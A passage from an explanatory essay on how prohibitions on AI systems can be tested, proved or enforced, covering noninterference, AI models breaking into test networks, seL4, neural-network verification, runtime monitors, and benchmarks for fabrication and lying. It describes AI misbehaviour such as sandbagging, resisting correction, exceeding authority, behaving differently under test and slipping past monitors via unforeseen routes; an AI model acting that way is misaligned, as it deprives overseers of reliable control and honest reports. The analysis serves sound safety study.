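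for every t and t′, if public inputs(t) = public inputs(t′), then public outputs(t) = public outputs(t′).

In the example, the public input is the clerk's question and the public output is the closing time. System 2 breaks the rule because it gives different answers to the same question.

Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this wider class hyperproperties. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and a system meets it if T ⊆ P, where T is the set of all runs the system can produce. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its full set of runs, so the condition becomes T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties also include requirements unrelated to secrets, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs, because whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on the others. Requirement A, finding the right report in at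 least 80 percent of queries, is also a hyperproperty if it covers all runs together.

Testers can check the simple version of noninterference by running trials in pairs. They change the secret, keep everything else the same and compare what the clerk sees. Similarly, computer scientists combine two copies of a system and analyze them as one. A difference between the copies' public answers is then an event in a single run of the combined system. The requirement that this never happens is a safety property, so one pair of runs with different public answers can refute it.

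This comparison is harder when a system answers partly at random, as language models usually do, because two different answers no longer prove a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, it outputs 1 in two-thirds of runs when the secret is 1 and in only one-third when the secret is 0. An observer who can query it repeatedly will soon learn the secret. To detect such a leak, testers would have to compare output frequencies over many runs, and the rule would have to cover probabilities.

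A more general version of noninterference, which allows for randomness, requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behavior of the other. Trials can't even refute this property, because testers who never see the third run may not have waited long enough.

An update can also introduce a leak. Suppose the maker of the random system releases a new version that always outputs the secret bit. The new version does nothing the old one couldn't do, so it satisfies every safety property the old one did. An agency that approves an update because it only removes some of the old behavior could therefore approve one that reveals the secret.

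### AI and the cost of searching

If a clean result only shows that a certain amount of searching found nothing, its value depends on how hard it is to search. AI has made searching much easier in 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, runs them against simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of the weaker networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

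AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that its security design had been reviewed and that it had no intentionally planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its own, at a median cost of $168. The head of AISI had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

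AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-monitored network without the error might have resisted the attack longer.

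Even so, this clearly shows that a failed attack doesn't prove a network is secure. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have recorded no break-ins to a carefully designed network, but a slightly newer model from the same company then broke in every time.

Models have also improved at finding flaws in real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, measured success on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent and 17 percent. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges, but that is again weak evidence that the elite targets are secure against the next model.

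Clean results now go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. That is nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the projection. Safeguards on commercial models may not delay attackers for long. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were six to ten months behind the best models, and it has since found a smaller gap. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the most recent jumps.

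Defenders can use the same models. During a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Using models this way may make patching more effective than it was in 1972. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and an owner who searches first can remove them. The owner loses this advantage if the attacker has a better model or if repairs are slow.

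An agency that cleared a system a few years ago because a red team found nothing should treat that clearance as out of date, even if the software hasn't changed. It needs to know which version the team attacked, what tools and access the team had, and how long it searched. It can then repeat the search with current models and decide whether the result is good enough for the secrets the system holds. Better attackers would matter less if the clearance rested instead on a small reference monitor that engineers had analyzed completely, but the agency would still have to check everything the monitor relies on.

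## Can a prohibition be proved or enforced instead of tested?

Engineers have two ways to support a claim of "never" without relying on trials. They can prove mathematically that a program never does the forbidden thing, whatever its inputs. Or they can leave the program unproved and add a simpler device that blocks the forbidden action. Anderson's reference monitor combined the two: it was supposed to block improper requests and be small enough to analyze completely. In the 1970s the mathematical tools were too weak for that analysis, and one attempt at UCLA finished about a fifth of its proofs.

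### How a proof covers every run

Suppose a counter starts at 0, each step adds or subtracts 2, and the requirement is that the counter shall never show 7. Testers could run it for years without confirming this, but it is easy to prove. The counter starts at an even number, and adding or subtracting 2 keeps it even, so it can never show 7, which is odd. A fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves, such as the counter being even, is called an invariant. If the forbidden event would violate an invariant, it cannot happen in any run, however long.

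Proofs about real software follow the same pattern with much harder invariants. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. seL4 is very small, with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly.

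The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request, and then a more detailed one. They proved that the C code can only behave in ways the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. Many security properties proved about the abstract specification therefore also hold for the code. The proof, which a computer checked, needed more than 150 invariants and 200,000 lines. It took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools, compared with 2.2 to design and write the kernel.

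Before verification of the kernel's C code began in earnest, ordinary use and work to adapt the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects. Verification found another 144. Many of these were simple typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the C compiler were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended it to the machine instructions that the compiler produces and added proofs about access control and information flow. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). They still cover only configurations that use a single processor core, and they don't rule out leaks through timing or faults in the chip.

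Recent defects in seL4 fit these limits. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fault that could crash the kernel and had been present since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists more problems that developers found while checking assumptions and extending the proofs in 2026. For version 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting a number of the issues.

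A proof also has to be updated when the software changes. Klein and colleagues found that small, local changes took little effort to verify again, but one change to less than 5 percent of the code took about a person-year, because it broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on. That much work would be impractical for software that its vendor replaces every few weeks.

AI is now reducing the effort that proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A small program can check each step, so nobody has to read the proofs, but people still have to read the statement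 that each one establishes.

*The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Researchers can narrow this gap by proving that a specification has particular desirable properties, as they did for seL4. But Heiser points out that nobody can prove a specification has every property its users expect, because those expectations are informal.

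### Attacking a proved helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program to test whether proofs would stop real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team began with six weeks of access to several vehicles, including their source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator.

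Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it would drop any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that it was free of a large class of memory errors that attackers often exploit. The red team got another six weeks and the new source code but failed to break in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers gave the quadcopter a second computer, which ran seL4 with two separate partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera program. Boeing engineers set up the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. This time the red team started inside the Linux partition with full administrator privileges. In six weeks, it failed to break out of the partition or disrupt either aircraft. During one flight, the team destroyed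 the quadcopter's camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, but it is much more convincing alongside a proof that software in one partition can't interfere with the other. The attackers then mainly test the proof's assumptions, such as whether the engineers configured the kernel correctly. Some assumptions went untested because the program ruled out physical attacks and assumed the hardware was correct.

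Fisher and colleagues give another example of errors outside what a proof covered. A researcher tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 errors, including a few in CompCert, which had a proof of correctness. The CompCert errors were in a part of the compiler that the proof left out and in the compiler's description of the hardware. Six years of computer time revealed no errors in the part that the proof covered.

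### Proving things about a neural network

seL4's programmers wrote every line with a purpose, and the proof follows their reasoning. A neural network consists of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, so there is no such reasoning to follow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, nevertheless proved prohibitions for some small networks.

The networks came from a prototype system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or carry on because the aircraft is "clear of conflict". Developers had tested an earlier version, a large lookup table, in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought such testing was not enough for networks, because their inputs vary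 continuously and a wrong instruction could lie between any two tested points.

Each network has 300 internal units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, x), so it passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If an analyst knew which of the two every unit was doing, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

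Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for a violation. The analyst describes the situation and the forbidden output as inequalities, and the program looks for numbers that satisfy them all. It lets some units temporarily break the max(0, x) rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when repairs to a unit keep failing. Splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Any solution the program finds is an input that violates the prohibition, and showing that no solution exists proves the prohibition for every input in the range.

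| Property | Result | Computing time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching | True for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Keep the "clear of conflict" score within a set limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | True for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
| Never rate "clear of conflict" the worst option in the same situation | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
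| Never advise a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in altitude | Ran out of time on the one network tested | none |
| After "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" at very different altitudes | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The proof in the first row covers high speeds, distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, and directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. The prohibition on strong turns was harder to check because it covered almost every position and speed the network could receive.

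The last false result confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. After the other false result, someone decided that the behavior was acceptable because the networks were designed to favor repeating their previous instruction. That may well be right, but a buyer should be wary of dropping a requirement after the system has failed it.

Even when Reluplex reports that a property holds, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors in its arithmetic could in principle make the proof wrong. They also did not prove that drones following the instructions would avoid collisions, which would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

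Verification tools have improved a lot since then. One of the best known, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025 and can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. Researchers are also still developing Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

However, for large networks these tools mostly prove local robustness, which is a much narrower claim. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every x′ whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most a small amount δ. In one of Reluplex's tests, a network was robust at δ = 0.025 but not at 0.05. Such a proof might show that slight changes in brightness can't make the network label one photograph of a truck as a "tank", but it wouldn't cover a different photograph.

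A language model has billions of parameters and accepts any text, and no current tool can prove that one never fabricates a citation. Faster tools might eventually handle the size, but nobody knows how to write a word like "misleading" as a mathematical condition, as an analyst using Reluplex can write "strong left turn" as an inequality between five scores.

### What a monitor can enforce

To prove that a system obeys a prohibition, engineers have to show that it does so in every possible situation. A monitor that blocks violations avoids this, the hardest part of a proof, because it only has to check the current situation.

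In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor checks each step a program is about to take and stops the program if the step would break the rule. It has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. It must therefore evaluate each run separately and detect a violation at a definite point in the run, so it can enforce only safety properties.

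For example, it can enforce "never send a message after reading a file" by tracking only whether the program has read a file. It can't enforce a liveness property such as "the assistant shall eventually reply". It also can't exactly enforce the rule against leaking the secret operation through the dining hall's closing time, because that requires comparing different runs.

A monitor could prevent that leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as never answering questions about closing times. Stricter rules also block harmless behavior, and the strictest possible rule blocks everything the program could do. Later researchers showed that monitors that can suppress or insert actions, instead of only stopping the program, can enforce some additional rules.

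Some safety properties are unenforceable too. If the assistant has to reply within ten seconds, stopping it after nine won't produce a reply, and the monitor can't keep time from passing. To enforce a property, the monitor needs enough control over the system to prevent the violation. It also has to see every relevant action, and the program must not be able to tamper with it.

It can be hard for a monitor to see every relevant action. Schneider notes that a program might have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor's definition of "send" has to include them all. A proof that the monitor works is of little use if the program can send messages by a route the monitor's designers forgot.

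### Taking over the controls

Stopping a program is usually safe, but not when it controls an aircraft in flight, so run-time assurance adds a backup action. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that can intervene and guide the system to a fail-safe condition. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs always produce the same response. The wrapper doesn't depend on how the autonomous software works, so engineers can put it around software that nobody fully understands.

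For example, suppose a drone must not cross a fence. It flies toward the fence at 20 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and takes half a second to react. It covers 10 meters while reacting and v²/2a, or 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters, while braking, so the wrapper must take over at least 50 meters before the fence. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 meters per second squared, the drone needs 60 meters, and a wrapper set to take over at 50 meters will let it cross.

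Real boundaries depend on many more quantities, including altitude, weight, fuel and damage. The Department of Defense calls it "a significant challenge" to define such a boundary and check it in real time. The wrapper also uses computing power, complicates the system, and needs its own verification. The guidebook suggests that machine learning could help detect anomalies. This might catch problems that a fixed rule would miss, but if the decision to intervene depends on a learned component, engineers must again verify a neural network.

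HACMS researchers built a wrapper of this kind for the Little Bird. It overrode the helicopter's other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, and seL4 protected the wrapper from tampering. In a demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave the area, whether it came from a maintenance worker or was preinstalled on a camera.

The best-known wrapper in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Earlier systems gave a warning, which doesn't help an unconscious pilot.

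The newer system combines the aircraft's position and motion with a stored terrain map. It continually predicts the path the F-16 would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path would pass too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the maneuver, and then returns control to the pilot. The forbidden event is easy to state as a condition on altitude and terrain, and the backup action is almost always the same.

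Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a sudden pull-up at the wrong moment could injure the pilot or cause a collision with another aircraft. The system that enforces a prohibition must therefore meet its own prohibition on causing harm. Pilots would also switch the system off if they found it annoying. For both reasons, the designers made it wait until almost the last moment, when a pilot who was paying attention would already have pulled up. The system also checks its own data and does not intervene when they seem unreliable, and the pilot can override it.

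Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system over several decades. Test pilots dived at the ground and flew toward mountains to see whether it would recover the aircraft in time. They also tested the first two requirements by flying ordinary low-level maneuvers to see whether the system would interrupt them needlessly.

The Air Force began fielding the system in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. These saves are strong evidence that the system can prevent crashes, but they don't establish how often it fails. That would require counting the times it failed to act when needed and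 the times it acted unnecessarily.

A similar approach was used for AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. In 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfighting contest held by DARPA, partly by attacking head-on at close range. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because they risk a collision. A simulated collision could not hurt anyone, so the AI had no incentive to avoid these attacks.

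AI software first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. It had to follow flight-safety rules like those for human pilots, such as keeping a minimum altitude and a minimum distance from the other aircraft. The X-62A could disconnect the software if the software exceeded preset limits, and safety pilots on board could also disconnect it. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do this during the dogfights. The program made 21 flights in this period. Even if none had a problem, the zero-failure bound would exclude only problem rates above about 13 percent per flight. The case for letting the AI fly therefore depended mostly on the preset limits and the safety pilots.

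### Where the dividing line falls

Proof and enforcement require someone to write the forbidden event as a condition that a machine can check with the data it has. A keep-out zone can be written this way because the zone is a set of coordinates and the aircraft's navigation system tracks its position.

Some prohibitions are clear but can't be reliably enforced because the system lacks the necessary data. A monitor could enforce "Do not engage friendly aircraft" by blocking every launch against one, if it could identify which aircraft were friendly. The Patriot's identification equipment didn't reliably provide that information in 2003, so a monitor using the same equipment would have made many of the same mistakes.

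A program can enforce Requirement B, the ban on citing reports that don't exist, by looking up each citation in the catalog and blocking any answer that cites a report not listed there. It could still miss a citation in ordinary prose, such as "last spring's naval review", just as Schneider's monitor could miss an obscure way of sending a message. The agency could reduce this risk by having the assistant choose catalog numbers and letting a separate program insert the titles. However, checking the catalog can't show whether a real report supports the claim it is cited for.

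Requirement C, the ban on misleading the analyst, has no such condition yet. The agency could ask another language model to judge each answer and block the ones that seem misleading. That might prevent many violations, but the judge would make mistakes at an unknown rate, which the agency would have to estimate by testing.

Much ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the implicit rules for how a program should work. These bugs rarely cause crashes or other failures that automated tools can recognize in any program, and the tools can't check for violations of rules that nobody wrote down.

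### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending proof to much more capable AI through a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The proof could be absolute or put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

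For the drone and its fence, the world model would contain the equations of flight and a maximum wind speed, and the specification would be that the drone never crosses the fence. The verifier would prove that no wind up to that speed could push the drone across. The proposal is ambitious because it aims to do the same for AI that runs power grids, designs drugs or acts more generally in the world.

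Supporters of proving a prohibition argue that ordinary testing can't rule out rare disasters, especially if an AI behaves differently during tests. They also expect AI to write most of the models and proofs. Anthropic's 123 libraries make this look much more plausible than it did in 2024. Even an untrustworthy AI could write the proof, since a simple checker would reject any false step.

Critics mostly doubt the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so a guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. To prove that a new molecule won't harm anyone, for example, researchers would need a far more detailed model of the human body than anyone has, and accurate data about the people who might take it.

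Supporters can reply that engineers don't need to predict everything, just as Sandia's weak link works without a prediction of how a fire will spread. A model that includes every plausible wind speed can be useful without forecasting the weather. This reply is convincing where known physics limits what can happen, but much less convincing where the outcome depends on how people respond to what an AI tells them.

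In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, warns that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. For example, engineers could prove that the assistant's citation checker works and that no other program can tamper with it, but the assistant could still mislead an analyst using only real reports.

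Requiring proof may also be impractical, because an AI that acts only when someone can prove the action safe may be too slow or restricted to compete with one that acts freely. Power grid operators might accept this disadvantage, because they already work within strict limits and blackouts are expensive. An intelligence agency would have more trouble, because it wants answers to questions that nobody anticipated, and it would have to specify in advance what each answer might lead an analyst to believe.

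## Are "do not deceive" and "do not fabricate" requirements of this kind?

Apart from competence, much of what people want from an AI system is that it not do certain things. It should not deceive its users, invent facts, exceed its authority or resist correction. It is partly right to call these prohibitions unverifiable, but they are hard to check for quite different reasons.

The bans on deception and fabrication concern dispositions, meaning what a system tends to do across situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish dispositions from capabilities in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In their example, a model knows enough to guide someone through making a biological weapon but declines to do so. Any system that writes fluent prose could mislead an analyst, so the intelligence agency learns little about its assistant's honesty by finding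 out whether it could.

### Four difficulties

A ban on conduct can be hard to verify for any of these reasons:

- Coverage: the ban applies in every situation, and testers can't try them all.
- Definition: people don't agree on what counts as a violation. If the assistant calls an analyst's weak draft "a promising start", one reader may see flattery and another may see tact.
- Hidden state: the violation depends on something testers can't observe directly, such as what the model represents as true. "The bridge is intact" can be a lie or an honest mistake, and the words are the same.
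- Comparison: testers can judge the conduct only against what the model would otherwise have done. A model that scores 60 percent on a test has deliberately underperformed only if it could have scored higher.

Only the coverage problem comes from requiring that a system never do something, rather than that it can do something. More trials help with coverage, up to a point, but do little for the other problems.

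The table gives a rough rating of how serious each difficulty is for six kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Coverage | Definition | Hidden state | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Deception | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Deliberate underperformance | High | Low | High | High |
| Exceeding authority | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Flattery of the user | High | High | Medium | High |
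| Resistance to correction | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Some of these ratings depend on circumstances. Exceeding authority is easy to recognize if someone has written down exactly what the system may do, because testers can check a log of its actions for anything not on the list. But written permissions usually have gaps. If an operator tells a system to free up disk space, it isn't obvious whether the system may delete old backups.

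Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, has the opposite problem. The idea is clear, but an answer that is bad on purpose can look exactly like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of the model Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but how much depends on how well the monitoring could tell the two apart.

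Flattery may be the hardest to define, because being too discouraging is also a fault. In June 2026, Anthropic described its Sonnet 5 model as markedly improved on flattery, but qualified this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault. A developer who counted only flattery could produce a needlessly discouraging model and record it as progress. Testers can partly avoid this problem by showing a model the same draft twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the praise differs, they have evidence of flattery without deciding how much praise the draft deserved.

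The opposite of resistance to correction is "corrigibility", which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe as the extent to which a system tolerates or assists corrective interventions. A refusal to shut down is clearly resistance. A model that argues against a correction and then complies is harder to classify, and one that only appears to have changed is harder still to detect.

### Fabrication can be counted

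Fabrication is the easiest of the six to test. A program can check requirement B, the ban on citing reports that don't exist, without any theory of what the model believed or would have written in other circumstances. Coverage is still a problem, but testers need huge numbers of trials only to confirm that violations are rare. Current models often fabricate when they answer hard questions from memory, so finding violations should take far fewer trials.

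The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The test counts hallucinations. This category is somewhat broader than fabrication because a wrong answer may also repeat an error from the training text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent or so.

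At that rate, testers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one false answer within 24 questions, and with 500 questions they could measure the rate to within about three percentage points. The agency's assistant should do better because it can search a library instead of relying on memory, but the agency would have to measure how much better.

These rates already matter to armed forces. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. They worry that operators will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. However, the hallucination rates they cite, 27 to 85 percent on short factual questions, come from a 2025 benchmark of older models.

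Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + declined).

For Fable 5.2, the rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that an earlier Google model had a rate of 91 percent in December 2025. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but that can hardly explain the difference, because the formula excludes questions a model gets right.

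A model can also get a low rate if it can answer few questions but declines the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has a rate of 8 percent, far lower than Fable 5.2's. It presumably declines most of the questions.

Some recent models have instead become less likely to decline a question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained seven points over its predecessor on this benchmark but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50 percent. Mythos 5.1 also declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and Anthropic found that its net accuracy score was slightly lower.

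### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked a widely used model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if testers count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. For a test set that is half valid statements and half errors, they prove that

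error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous, respectively. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is small, because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

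Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. To estimate how many similar facts are missing from the training text, the paper uses the share of facts that appear in it exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

This does not make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a result by Xu and colleagues that seems to contradict this, a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, so "I don't know" would presumably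 count too. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a system that avoids fabrication by saying "I don't know", if the agency accepts that as an answer.

For the second part of the explanation, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from teaching the model to admit ignorance in the later stage of training. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which beats zero even if p is 1/365. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

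Human preferences may add to the pressure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the reward models used in training also score confident answers higher than abstention. Searching the library doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess is still worthwhile if the assistant finds nothing and the grader gives no credit for saying so.

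Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a guess with an 80 percent chance of being right loses one point on average.

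The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical, more cautious model that knows half the answers and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent.

| Per 1,000 questions | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 500 |
| Wrong | 120 | 20 |
| Declined or partial | 90 | 480 |
| Score with no penalty | 790 | 500 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 670 | 480 |
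| Score with a penalty of 9 | −290 | 320 |

The cautious model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 2.9 times the credit for a correct one. (Fable 5.2 might decline more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.) The agency has to make the same judgment about requirements A and B. If the assistant misses a report, an analyst may have to search by hand, while a false citation could end up in a briefing.

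The explanation makes a persuasive case that the incentive exists, but it is less clear how much of the problem the incentive causes. The drop from 91 to 4 percent between Google's models suggests that developers have a lot of control over fabrication, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that Google achieved the drop by changing how it graded answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the record score of an earlier model, Fable 5, to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate, so even a test that penalizes wrong answers can reward a model that guesses often, if it also answers enough questions correctly.

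### What counts as a lie

Whether a citation is false does not depend on what the model represents as true, but deception requires a system to cause a false belief by saying or doing something that it represents as misleading. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) focuses on lying, which it defines as making a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B, with the intent that someone accept S as true.

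Honesty in this sense is separate from accuracy. Suppose a model wrongly concludes from its records that a bridge is intact. If it tells an analyst so, it is inaccurate but honest, whereas if it says the bridge is down, it is lying even though the statement is true. Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so a model can appear more honest just because it knows more.

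It is controversial whether language models have beliefs at all. Ren and colleagues avoid most of that debate by treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Their benchmark, whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, works like this:

1. Testers give the model a "pressure prompt", written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some purpose. For example, the model might have to write for an employer who would benefit if people thought the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5 percent.
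2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model reads each answer and records what it claims about the fact.
4. A program compares the claim made under pressure with the neutral answers. If they conflict, the model has lied. If the model evades the question, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the program doesn't count a lie.

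The researchers keep 500 of the benchmark's 1,500 examples private so they can detect models trained on the public ones. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. They include asking a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, testing whether it sticks to a falsehood it told earlier, and giving it facts privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else. In this last kind, testers don't have to ask what the model believes, because they supplied the facts.

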